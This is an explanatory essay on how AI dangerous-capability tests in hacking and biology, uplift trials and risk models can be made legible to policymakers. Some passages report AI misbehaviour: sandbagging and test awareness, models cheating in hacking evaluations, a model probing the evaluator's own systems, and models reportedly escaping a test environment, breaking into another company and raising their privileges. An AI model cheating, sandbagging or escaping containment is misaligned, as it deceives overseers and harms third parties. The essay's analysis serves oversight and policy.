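# Making dangerous AI capabilities clear to policymakers before they cause visible harm

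## Dangerous capabilities, the tests for them and the people who decide

A dangerous capability is something an AI system can do, or help a person do, that could cause severe harm. Researchers can often detect one by testing a system before anyone uses it to hurt people. The finding then has to reach legislators, ministers and officials, most of whom are not specialists, in a form that lets them decide whether to act.

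Hacking gives the clearest recent example. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body set up in November 2023, builds simulated company networks and lets AI models attack them. One of these, The Last Ones, has 32 steps from first reconnaissance to full control and would take a human about 20 hours. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April 2026). By December, two OpenAI models had beaten Zero Energy, a network with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both succeeded in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to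 Thesis9's news article *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, describes a study in which non-experts were asked to write protocols (step-by-step laboratory instructions) for viral recovery, the process of obtaining live virus from its genetic material. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high for people with an AI model as for people with only the internet. This result does not show whether the same people could have carried out the protocols.

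Capability, hazard, risk and harm mean different things, though people often use them interchangeably. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence that grew out of a 2023 summit of governments, defines capabilities as the tasks a system can perform, and how competently, in specific conditions. A hazard is any event or activity with the potential to cause harm, and a risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. Harm is the injury, death or loss itself. A model that can help a novice write a virus protocol therefore has a capability. Selling that model without protections creates a hazard, which is latent as long as it has caused no visible damage. The size of the risk depends on who would want to misuse the model, what else they would need and how bad the result would be. An official would be mistaking a capability for a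 risk if they took "4.7 times the odds" to mean the odds of an epidemic.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that a capability is value neutral and becomes risky only through an actor's intentions and actions. Carter Musheno illustrates this with a gate and a ladder in *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington. The gate is the point at which a given harmful outcome becomes feasible for a given actor, and the ladder is the expertise, money and materials the actor already has. AI can add rungs to the ladder. It may explain uranium enrichment, but it does not supply centrifuges, so the same model is of little use to a lone amateur but may help a state with a nuclear industry a good deal. Hacking fits this picture less well because the model can do most of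 the work by itself.

### Three kinds of evidence

A capability evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do. AISI's tests include sets of open-ended biology questions, exercises in which a model must break into a system to retrieve a hidden "flag", and the simulated networks. The score depends partly on elicitation, the effort testers make to draw out a model's full ability. AISI let Mythos Preview process up to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) on its networks, and performance was still improving at that limit. The score also depends on whether testers leave on the model's safeguards, which are measures such as refusals, filters and account bans that stop it from giving dangerous help. AISI disabled the cyber safeguards for Zero Energy, so its result describes the models' abilities rather than what a member of the public could get them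 to do.

Red-teaming is testing in which people act as adversaries to find harmful behaviour or weak safeguards. Red-teamers change their approach as they learn how a model responds, whereas a fixed test gives every model the same tasks. For some categories of malicious request, AISI's experts needed 40 times as much effort to get past the safeguards of one model as they had needed for another released six months earlier. They still got past the safeguards of every system they tested. Bengio and colleagues warn that when a red team finds no risks, this does not mean the risks are low, particularly if the team had limited access or resources.

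An uplift study compares how well people do a task with and without an AI system. What they can do without it, for example with a search engine, is the baseline. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to work with either AI models or the internet alone. Both groups attempted five laboratory tasks that together model reverse genetics, the technique of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The trial ran for eight weeks, with 39 four-hour sessions, and, as CSIS reports, found no significant effect of AI on completing the multistage work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), which tested work done on a computer, access to models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. On one virology test, their average score was 0.277 with a model and 0.051 without. The models in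 these studies seem to have helped novices far more with knowledge and planning than with laboratory work. This may not hold for the models of December 2026, since the laboratory trial tested those of mid-2025.

Uplift is the improvement over what people can do without AI, so a study can miss it if unaided volunteers can already complete most of the protocol. *Measuring skill-based uplift* recommends making the task harder in ways that would hinder the unaided group, such as by limiting time or mislabelling samples. It also recommends starting from a risk model, a step-by-step account of how a capability could lead to harm, so that the study measures help with a step that matters.

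Developers usually publish these results in a model report, also called a system card, which describes a model's tests and risks. They leave out some details because a true finding can be an information hazard, meaning that publishing it could help someone cause harm. AISI likewise does not disclose the details of its high-risk test tasks.

A capability threshold is a level of ability, set in advance, at which a developer or government has promised to take a stated action. In OpenAI's framework, as Bengio and colleagues summarise it, a model that could amplify existing pathways to severe harm counts as "High" and requires safeguards and security controls. One that could open unprecedented new pathways counts as "Critical" and requires OpenAI to halt development until its protections meet a stricter standard. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not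 rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Nobody had shown that the models would do so, so the evidence was weaker than many people assume when they hear that a model has "triggered" a threshold.

### Who decides, and how fast

Legislators make law, hold hearings and approve spending, and their staff do much of the reading and drafting. California's legislature passed SB 53, which requires developers to share certain information about AI risks. Ministers and their equivalents can fund a testing institute, direct a department or sponsor a bill, and a state governor can veto a bill. Security officials can warn the organisations they protect and help design better tests. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre advised AISI on its harder test networks and runs a scheme that teaches basic defences. Regulators apply rules made by others and, where those rules allow,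 can demand documents or penalise a company.

The people who decide have little time. Bengio and colleagues observe that the best systems improve significantly from month to month, while major legislation typically takes years to draft, negotiate and implement. About eight months passed between the first complete attack on The Last Ones and the defeat of Zero Energy, and many bills don't leave committee in that time. Agencies are not always faster. In 2023 the US health department issued a framework for screening orders of synthetic DNA. Such screening is one of the physical barriers to making a virus from a protocol. An update to the framework was due in August 2025, and CSIS found it still unfinished a year later.

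Ministers and security officials can act within days if they have to, but a test result competes for their attention with all their other work. Even the UK's minister for AI is also the minister for online safety. It is hard to establish how many minutes these people can give to a finding, but writers plainly assume they have few. The *International AI Safety Report*, which runs to more than 150 pages before its references, opens with a three-page executive summary.

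### The evidence dilemma

Slow institutions matter more because officials cannot safely wait for proof. Bengio and colleagues say governments face an "evidence dilemma" because AI systems change quickly while evidence about their risks emerges slowly. A government that acts early may impose measures that turn out to be ineffective, needless or harmful, and such measures can become entrenched. If it waits for conclusive data, it may leave society exposed to a serious harm that it could have prevented.

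Dangerous capabilities are hard to demonstrate to policymakers partly because a model's test results do not reliably predict what it will do in the world. Developers also know things about their models that outsiders do not, and competition gives them reasons to keep that information private. Waiting for conclusive evidence is riskier for some dangers than for others. Cyberattacks leave traces, and security teams have already documented attackers using AI. For an AI-assisted biological weapon, there might be no conclusive evidence until an attack happens.

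The two mistakes also differ in how easily they can be undone. A legislature can repeal a bad rule, though it may be slow to do so, but nobody can recall a model once its developer has released the weights (the numbers that make it work) for anyone to download. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) quotes an earlier edition of the same international assessment on the worst case, in which waiting after a sudden leap in capabilities could "even make mitigation impossible".

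### The dispute over evidence-based policy

People who accept this description still disagree about what policy should follow. The case for requiring strong evidence first took shape in 2024, during the debate over SB 1047, a California bill on the most advanced models. In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2024) argued that if policymakers pursue "highly committal" policy, the evidence of the risks should meet a high standard. They warned that a law written without a clear understanding of the danger may do more harm than good, and pointed out that existing rules singled out models by the amount of computing used in training, with no solid evidence for the chosen thresholds. They wanted research on marginal risk, the risk that AI adds beyond that of existing tools such as search engines. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September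 and called for an approach grounded in empirical evidence.

In *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst*, the venture capitalist Martin Casado (2024) took a harder line, arguing against any departure from existing regulation until the marginal risks are understood. His best example is GPT-2, an early OpenAI model that many people had called too dangerous to release. Far more powerful models had since been in use for years with little effect on the threats people face. The example is a good reason not to trust alarm alone, but an official can learn little from it about a model with different abilities. Casado also complained that talk of marginal risk rested on "research questions and hypotheticals". That was reasonable in December 2024, but it no longer describes the evidence now that researchers have run randomised trials against an internet baseline, though the results of those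 trials differ.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) reply in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that the evidence a government is waiting for will not appear on its own. Companies disclose selectively. After Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened users in 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published an account of what had gone wrong. Researchers study what is easy to measure. A technology can look safe until its first disaster, as the space shuttle Challenger did through nine successful launches. Industries facing regulation, including tobacco companies in the 1960s, have also asked for more proof in order to delay it.

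Casper and colleagues base their proposal on a distinction between substantive and process regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers can do with their systems, and process regulation limits how they go about it. In food law, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a nutrition label requirement is process. Casper and colleagues concede that thin evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule. But they argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules, because those rules produce the missing evidence. They list 15, including registration of advanced models, risk assessments by independent outsiders, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. By their count, the UK had adopted only one of the 15 as of February 2025, a government institute.

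Compulsory disclosure matters to the argument because companies have a reason not to write dangers down. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice warning companies that an engineer's email about a design fault can be shown to a jury. They also respond to the objection that disclosure is a slippery slope towards heavier rules, arguing that if it does lead to heavier rules, that will be because people found the information persuasive.

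The two camps agree on more than their slogans suggest. Bommasani and colleagues also want more transparency, an early-warning system and perhaps a registry, and they reserve the high standard of evidence for policies that commit a government heavily. *The California Report* likewise responds to the evidence dilemma by recommending public disclosure, access for outside researchers and reporting of adverse events. Casper and colleagues therefore seem to have the stronger argument on process rules, though they mostly assert the low cost of such rules rather than measure it. Their history is also selective, since it consists of cases in which the people who raised the alarm were right. They do not settle how much evidence should be enough for a substantive rule, such as a limit on releasing a model.

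### From test to decision

A government with all 15 measures in place would still have to decide what to do about test results, which pass through several people first. In the case of Zero Energy, for example, the test is a set of attacks on a simulated network. Somebody then has to estimate what success there means for a real hospital or power company. Unlike those organizations, the simulation had no staff watching for intruders, and Thesis9 notes that a setup error gave the model a head start.

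Even careful authors can easily misstate an estimate when they put it into words. *LLM Novice Uplift* describes novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate, but a rise from about 5% to just over 17% is a factor of roughly three and a half. The larger number is a ratio of odds. Someone, perhaps the company that sells the model or a public body, then presents the finding in a written report or a live demonstration. The choice of channel determines who hears it. For example, until its first public trends report in December 2025, the AI Security Institute shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies.

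The finding finally reaches someone with limited time and particular powers, who decides what to do and may decide to do nothing. It is legible to that person if a non-specialist can tell from it what the testers found, how certain they are, what harm it could lead to and what can be done. An official who is told only that "the model hacked the network in all 12 attempts" knows what the testers found, but can't tell that a caveat about the test having no defenders was dropped two steps earlier.

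## What a capability test can and cannot show

The absence of defenders in a hacking test matters to an official because it shows how far the test was from a real attack. Tests vary widely in how realistic they are. Wei (2025), in *Policy-Oriented AI Evaluations*, described a ladder of tests used at RAND, an American policy research institute. Multiple-choice questions are at the bottom, followed by open questions and long tasks that a model has to carry out itself, and trials that measure how much a model helps people are at the top. Tests higher up more closely resemble what an attacker would have to do, but they take more money, time and expert labour.

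### The ladder of tests

A multiple-choice test measures whether a model can recognise a right answer. The Virology Capabilities Test, from 2025, is a hard version. Its questions cover problems that come up in virology experiments, and a person or model must pick out every true statement from a list. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, gives the best model's score as 43.8%, against 22.1% for virologists answering questions in their own areas. That model, OpenAI's o3, did better than 94% of the experts, according to METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

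The virologists' score is better than it looks, because a correct answer requires picking out every correct statement in a list of four to ten. Somebody guessing on the shortest list would be right about one time in 16. An official may infer from these scores that a model has specialist knowledge that used to require a virologist, but not that it is twice as good as virologists at virology, because choosing statements from a list is a small part of their job.

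Open questions require the model to write its own answer, without hints from a list of options. Another AI model usually marks the answer, using a rubric written by experts. A good score supports the claim that the model can explain a procedure or diagnose a fault in writing. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, an account of its first year of testing, warns against drawing strong claims from automated tests alone, because they do not mirror how people use models and the marking can be wrong. AISI planned to use automated tests as a first filter, with light tests taking a few days and a worrying result leading to up to several weeks of expert red-teaming and human trials.

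Long tasks measure whether a model can plan and carry out many steps with tools, as in AISI's simulated networks. In biology, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that AI agents did better than the median expert at designing DNA fragments and automating laboratory equipment. LatchBio, a biology software company, ran 22 pairings of a model with a set of tools on its own 111 biosecurity tasks, and their pass rates ranged from 25.4% to 50.3%. An official may infer that a particular model with particular tools can do this kind of work without help, at least in a tidy setting. Real laboratories are less tidy. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, from November 2026, points out that tests built on charts and images from scientific papers may miss the ambiguity of ordinary laboratory results. (A "wet lab" is one where people handle liquids, cells and other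 samples.)

LatchBio left out attempts in which the model refused to answer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, the computer-based study of novices, counted refusals as zero when scoring models on one of its long tasks. An official who sees a low score therefore needs to know whether the model could not do the work or refused to, since a determined user may get around a refusal.

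Some researchers now test models on real tasks outside any simulation. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent build a simple phone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The agent succeeded with one avoidable human intervention, after it could not locate some credentials it had stored. The run cost about $1,000, including $25 for development. One such success is good evidence that a task is feasible, and so a useful early warning, but it gives little indication of how often the agent would succeed.

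A human uplift trial is the only kind of test on the ladder that directly measures the difference a model makes. If researchers assign people at random and the groups are large enough, an official may infer that the model caused the difference, for those people and that task. These trials are slow, however. The laboratory trial of 153 novices ended in August 2025, and by the time its paper appeared the following February, developers had released better models. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT*, a reflection by someone who worked on that trial, concludes that rigorous long studies do not fit commercial release schedules. It proposes running such trials about every six months to check what the results of cheaper tests mean.

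AISI's similar idea was to use human studies to learn what score on a cheap test should worry people, then track scores from model to model. This only works if success on the cheap test correlates with success in the laboratory, and so far the correlation looks weak.

### What the trials found

The earliest trials scored written plans. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 RAND study that randomly assigned 15 red teams to plan biological attacks with the internet alone or with a language model as well. The two groups' plans did not differ significantly in viability (p = 0.64). If the model had made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least that large 64% of the time. OpenAI's trial of GPT-4 the same year found at most a mild gain. Both studies tested models from 2023,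 so officials should not cite them as evidence about models on sale in December 2026.

*LLM Novice Uplift* gave novices much better models, and up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Novices with AI did better than novices without it on seven of eight sets of tasks. They also beat experts on three of the four tests for which the researchers had expert scores, including the Virology Capabilities Test, where they averaged 0.277 and the experts averaged 0.222. These are large effects, but the sample was small. By the paper's description, ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered the written questions. The overall odds ratio was 4.16, with a 95% interval of 2.63 to 6.87. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, published months later, repeats the mistake of reading this ratio to mean that novices with AI were "4.16 times more accurate".

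*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports a laboratory trial that defined success in advance as completing three tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus of a type that laboratories use to carry genes into cells. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory but were told only the goal of each task, and the AI developers' safety filters were off. Of the 77 people with AI, 4 completed all three tasks (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 who had only the internet (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

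Other results from the same trial suggest that AI did help. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3% of the internet group. That difference narrowly missed significance (p = 0.059), even on a one-sided test, which looks only for improvement. People with AI also succeeded about six days sooner. When the researchers broke the work into 22 steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate at 21 of them. They also pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. They had not planned this analysis before the trial, so it deserves less weight than the main result. I read it as a sign of modest help rather than proof.

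Gupta and colleagues, most of them at Amazon, ran the largest of these studies. They asked 527 people with limited scientific training to write plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Some used an unreleased Amazon model from the start, some used only the internet, and some wrote with the internet and revised their plan with the model a day later. Experts graded the plans without knowing which ones the model had helped with. To count as "material uplift", an improvement had to be statistically significant, cover at least a tenth of the grading scale, and appear both in plans written from scratch and in revised ones.

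Only the radiological plans passed that test. The biological ones showed the least uplift of the four kinds. Yet experts rated the model's instruction as expert-level or better in 19% of the biological cases and 69% of the chemical ones. Tests that grade only what a model writes can mislead, because excellent instruction made little measurable difference to plans that people could already draft with a search engine. Amazon then retrained the model and updated its filters, and in a repeat test the model no longer exceeded the thresholds. Nobody carried out any of the plans, so the grades are experts' predictions.

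### Why written tests and the laboratory disagree

Part of the gap arises because experts write the questions in tests like the Virology Capabilities Test, in precise technical language, and put them straight to the model, while a novice has to work out what to ask and then judge the answer. *LLM Novice Uplift* found that models working alone often beat novices who had the same kind of models to help them. On one molecular biology test, the best model scored 0.492 by itself, while novices with AI averaged 0.253. The novices failed to draw out everything the models could do, and may have made the results worse.

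Some laboratory skills are also hard to teach through text. Both groups in the laboratory trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Between weeks two and eight, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Four in ten people in the AI group never uploaded a photograph to the model.

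In a November 2026 reanalysis of the trial, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues at SecureBio (a biosecurity non-profit) and RAND found that many participants in the AI group used the wrong fragments in the DNA assembly task. Choosing the right fragments from a set is a computing problem and needs no manual skill. Many commentators had taken the trial as proof that hands-on skill is the real barrier to making a virus. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as requesting the right materials, and only 12 of them succeeded, which made the bench work look like the obstacle. But the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks showed that many of the 56 had requested several fragments, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people used both the right fragments and the right method.

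On the new count, up to 41% of those who could have succeeded did so (12 of 29), rather than about 21% (12 of 56). The higher figure may overstate novices' bench skills, since the people who chose the right fragments were perhaps more able to begin with. Still, bad advice clearly accounts for some of the failures, and Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes. Better models can prevent failures caused by wrong answers, even if they may not make up for a lack of manual skill, so the 2025 result gives officials a poor guide to what a trial run today would find.

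The choice of task also affects the result. Over half of the internet group grew cells, which left limited room for AI to improve on that rate, while very few people in either group could complete the whole sequence. In one virology task in *LLM Novice Uplift*, both groups received the key scientific paper, and the advantage of AI disappeared. The internet group averaged 0.582 and the AI group 0.534. The researchers suspect that AI would otherwise have helped mainly by finding that paper. They accidentally left out part of the instructions for this task, so the result is only suggestive.

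The three studies published in 2026 all tested people with little training. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with basic university biology may gain more than novices, because they can ask better questions and check the answers. A small effect on novices therefore does not show that a trained biologist would gain little.

### Reading "no significant uplift"

Suppose a trial gives a model to 60 people and only a search engine to another 60. Six people with the model (10%) and three without it (5%) complete the task, so the model appears to have doubled the success rate.

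With so few successes, chance could easily have produced that gap. The usual way to express this is a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in 95% of repeated trials. For a ratio of two rates, statisticians work on the logarithmic scale, where the standard error here is:

√(1/6 − 1/60 + 1/3 − 1/60) ≈ 0.68

Multiplying this by 1.96 and converting back from logarithms gives a factor of about 3.8. The interval therefore runs from about 0.5 (2.0 divided by 3.8) to about 7.6 (2.0 multiplied by 3.8). The data are compatible with a model that halves people's chances and with one that multiplies them by more than seven. Because the interval includes 1.0, which would mean no effect, the researchers report "no significant uplift". An official who takes this to mean "no uplift" would be wrongly reassured, because the measurement is too imprecise to rule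 out a large effect.

If the trial had been ten times as large, with the same success rates, the interval would have run from about 1.3 to 3.1, and the doubling would have been statistically significant. Trials of that size are rare. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 10%, a trial needs roughly 430 people in each group, more than five times as many as in the laboratory trial.

The laboratory researchers had expected to need far fewer participants because they planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. Outside forecasters also expected more people to succeed than did. The researchers calculate that, at the success rates they actually saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, an effect that many biosecurity officials would care about.

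But a null result is still informative. The trial's interval for completing all three tasks has an upper limit of 2.62, so access to AI probably did not make novices four or five times as likely to succeed. Of the 77 people with AI, 73 failed to complete the sequence in eight weeks, even in a laboratory that had been equipped for them. These results gave officials good reason to worry less that the models of mid-2025 could turn almost anyone into a virologist.

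### Why failing a test proves little

If a model breaks into a simulated network without cheating, the test shows that it can do so. A failure could mean that the model lacks the ability or that the testers didn't find a way to bring it out. Tests can therefore set a lower bound on what a model can do but no upper bound, as Barnett and Thiergart (2024) explain in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*.

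In an early hacking test, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a set of software flaws known as buffer overflows. Other researchers then gave the same model better tools and procedures, called scaffolding, and it exploited 71% at the first attempt and 100% when it could try several times. A minister who had read only the first result would have been badly misinformed about what the model could do.

Testers can improve elicitation by rewording their instructions, giving a model tools, training it further on similar problems or removing its safeguards. AISI acknowledged in *Early lessons* that it had a long way to go before it could say it was getting as much out of a model as a motivated attacker might. Too much tuning can also inflate a score if testers improve their methods on the same tasks they later use for scoring, so AISI uses separate tasks for tuning and scoring.

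How much this matters depends on the danger. Barnett and Thiergart accept that for misuse by humans, testers only need to be better than the likely attackers at drawing out a model's abilities. It is plausible that testers are better at this than a lone amateur, but much less plausible that they are better than a state. If a developer releases the weights, it is no longer plausible that testers will stay ahead, because attackers can then work on the model for as long as they like.

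Even with perfect elicitation, a run of failures leaves room for a real chance of success. If a model succeeds with probability p on each attempt, the chance that it fails n independent attempts in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that would still produce such a run at least 5% of the time is the upper 95% bound, and for all but small n it comes to about 3/n:

| Attempts, all failures | Upper 95% bound on the success rate |
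|---|---|
| 10 | about 26% (3/n gives 30%) |
| 60 | about 5% |
| 300 | about 1% |

A model that fails to break into a simulated network ten times out of ten might still succeed about a quarter of the time. Even a 1% success rate matters if an attacker can easily repeat the attempt, since 100 tries would give a 63% chance of at least one success. These estimates assume that the attempts are independent and that the attacker works the same way as the testers. If the testers used poor scaffolding, even 300 failures would be weak evidence about what the model could do with better tools.

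A model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. To do this, it would have to suspect that someone was testing it. That suspicion is now common, at least in tests of how models behave. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended. But a model can suspect a test without deliberately failing it. In its December 2025 trends report, AISI had found that models could underperform when told to but had no evidence of them doing so spontaneously, according to *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026) by the law firm CMS. The 96% figure is therefore a reason to check for sandbagging, but not to throw out every low score.

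Cheating has the opposite effect: it can make a model look more able than it is. The AI Security Institute (AISI) counts it as cheating when a model goes outside a task's scope or breaks an explicit rule to take a shortcut to the goal, for instance by searching the web for the answer. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports cheating rates for five models in AISI's hacking tests, with 475 runs each, ranging from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. AISI treats these figures as lower bounds because its automated monitor may have missed some cheating.

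In one case, AISI set up a test wrongly, making it impossible to solve. The model wrote code and ran it on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own testing systems, which set off a security alert. The run would have been scored as a failure, although the model had shown persistence and initiative that a security official would want to know about. Other runs might be scored as successes when the model had looked up the answer. Officials can put more trust in a result if somebody has read the logs of what the model did.

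A test also becomes less useful once the leading models all score near the top, because it can no longer show which is more capable or how fast they are improving. The RAND study *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that this had happened to many tasks in biology benchmarks. The recent gains were mostly on difficult tasks that researchers think matter more for real risks, so the average score across all questions may barely change while a model gets much better at those tasks. Kapoor and colleagues add that any task precise enough to score automatically is also precise enough for a developer to train on, so a high score may partly reflect training for the test.

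### "We cannot rule out"

Anthropic was one of the developers that strengthened their safeguards in 2025 without showing that a model had crossed a capability threshold. That May it released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections, which it calls AI Safety Level 3, because, unlike with earlier models, it could not rule out that the model needed them. *LLM Novice Uplift* says that Anthropic's trials, in which novices using the model showed notable uplift on acquiring biological weapons, contributed to the decision.

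"We cannot rule out" here means that Anthropic's tests had failed to show that the model was safely below the threshold. Anthropic applied the protections for that reason, so the burden of proof was on showing that the model was safe. The phrase does not give a probability, and it would be equally true if Anthropic thought there was a 2% or a 60% chance that the model had crossed the threshold.

The trials had shown some uplift, but Anthropic had not established that the model could help a novice build a weapon. An alarmed reader may think it had, while a reader inclined to be reassured may think the company found no danger and took precautions anyway. The reassured reader may also overlook how much depends on the protections. If they work, they reduce the risk from the model that the public can use, but they don't show that the underlying model is harmless.

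The phrase also covers very different kinds of evidence. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes three ways for a developer to show that a model's risk is low enough without safeguards. The developer can show that the model is less capable than one already judged safe, that it cannot help with some step that would otherwise stop an attacker, or that people who use it do no better in a simulation of the threat than people without it. A company's most capable model will usually fail the comparison with older models. If it also does well on every test of the difficult steps, the developer is left with the simulation, a human trial with the problems of size and speed described above.

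*LLM Novice Uplift* notes that previous uplift studies had as few as eight to ten participants. A trial that small can rule out very little. A developer with a dangerous model and one with a weak trial could both truthfully write that they cannot rule out serious uplift. As existing tests become less informative, this may become true of every new leading model, and officials will learn less from the statement each time.

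Evaluators can make more informative statements even when the evidence is incomplete. The laboratory researchers wrote that their pooled estimate made an effect above about 2.6-fold unlikely for a typical task, which gives officials a rough upper limit on the likely effect. In its assessment of a group of OpenAI models, SecureBio wrote that one reason for its remaining doubt was that it had not systematically tested whether a highly motivated user could get around the safeguards, so officials know to ask for that test next.

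## From a test result to an estimate of harm

Suppose a trial showed that, with an AI model's help, ten more of every hundred science graduates could make an influenza virus. An official would still not know how much more likely this makes an epidemic. Righetti (2025) examines this question in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*. The answer depends largely on things that no trial measures, such as how many people would want to cause an epidemic and how many of them the police would catch. A risk model combines these things with the trial result.

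### Four numbers multiplied together

In its simplest form, a risk model multiplies four numbers:

H = N × a × p × D

H is the expected harm per year. N is the number of people or groups capable of attempting the attack, a is the average number of attempts each makes in a year, p is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and D is the average loss when one does. For a rare attack, a is a tiny fraction: the chance that a given actor tries at all that year. The harm that an AI model adds is the difference between this product with the model (subscript 1) and without it (subscript 0):

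ΔH = N₁a₁p₁D₁ − N₀a₀p₀D₀

If 200 criminal groups each try to attack small firms 50 times a year, 2% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $500,000, the expected harm is $100 million a year. An AI model that raises the success rate to 3% adds $50 million. If the model also makes the attack easy enough for another 200 groups to attempt, the added harm is $200 million in total. A test that measured only the success rate would miss three quarters of that.

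Most attacks have several steps, and the attacker has to get through all of them. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) estimate the chance of success by multiplying the chances of getting through each step, given success at the one before. If four steps each succeed 90% of the time and a fifth succeeds 5% of the time, the whole attack works about 3.3% of the time. If AI makes one of the easy steps certain, that rises only to 3.6%, but if AI raises the hard step to 50%, it rises to 33%. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) recommends building risk models partly because they may reveal a step at which attackers without AI nearly always fail, so that evaluators know what to test.

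### Six questions about a hacking result

CSIS lists six things that a dangerous-capability evaluation should establish. Here they are for Zero Energy, the simulated network that two OpenAI models beat in every completed run:

| Item | What the test showed | What an official would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful outcome | Full control of a simulated company network | The likely loss to a real company |
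| Actor, and what the actor already has | Someone with about $50 and an AI model whose safeguards are off | Who could get such access |
| Bottleneck removed | Finding a way in and linking the steps without an expert | Whether lack of expertise is what stops real attackers |
| Size of the change | An earlier model never succeeded; the quickest successful run took 5 hours 18 minutes | How often skilled people without AI would succeed |
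| Remaining obstacles | None from human defenders, since the network had none | Whether alert staff would stop the attack |
| Use for defence | The same skill can find flaws for their owners to fix | Whether defenders get the model first |

An accident in July 2026 provided some evidence of how AI models handle real obstacles. OpenAI disclosed that models taking an internal hacking test had escaped from their isolated environment, broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, and obtained information that helped them cheat on the test. According to OpenAI's preliminary account, the models exploited a previously unknown vulnerability, gave themselves greater privileges and moved from system to system. AI models can evidently get through a real company's defences without a person directing the attack, but one case is not enough to estimate how often they would.

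The calculation should include defence because defence lowers p for every attacker, including those who don't use AI. CSIS reports that AI systems in a US government competition found 18 previously unknown flaws in real software and produced 11 patches. After the break-in, Hugging Face used AI to reconstruct more than 17,000 logged events in hours rather than days. In principle, a model that is good at hacking could reduce total harm if defenders used it early and widely enough.

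Full answers to all six questions would still not give a risk estimate, which also depends on how many such actors there are and how often they would try. Those two numbers come from outside AI testing.

### An epidemic started by a few people

Righetti, a researcher at GovAI, tried to supply the missing numbers for one narrow danger, in which one to five people, not directed by any state or organisation, engineer a virus and start an epidemic that kills more than 10,000. The risk model has six factors: the number of people with the money and education to attempt this, the share who could make a virus in a laboratory, the share who could also do so in the real world without being stopped, the share who would try in a given year, the chance that a release becomes an epidemic, and the number of deaths.

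Righetti estimates that, without AI, about 89,000 people could do it and the chance of such an epidemic is 0.15% a year. The AI scenario assumes that a trial has found the ten-point rise among science graduates, that a panel of security experts has rated AI-assisted attack plans as satisfactory, and that nobody has added safeguards. In that scenario, the number of capable people rises elevenfold, to 981,000, and the annual chance rises sevenfold, to about 1%. The chance rises less than the number of people because most of the newly capable people are not trained biologists, and Righetti assumes that trained biologists are more likely to try.

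Righetti estimates from past terrorist plots, surveys and gym membership data that roughly half of would-be attackers give up each time the required effort doubles. Of those who last a month, about a third would still be working after three months and 8% after a year. An AI model that helped only the most patient would therefore add little to the total. To have a large effect, it would have to help people who now quit within three to six months.

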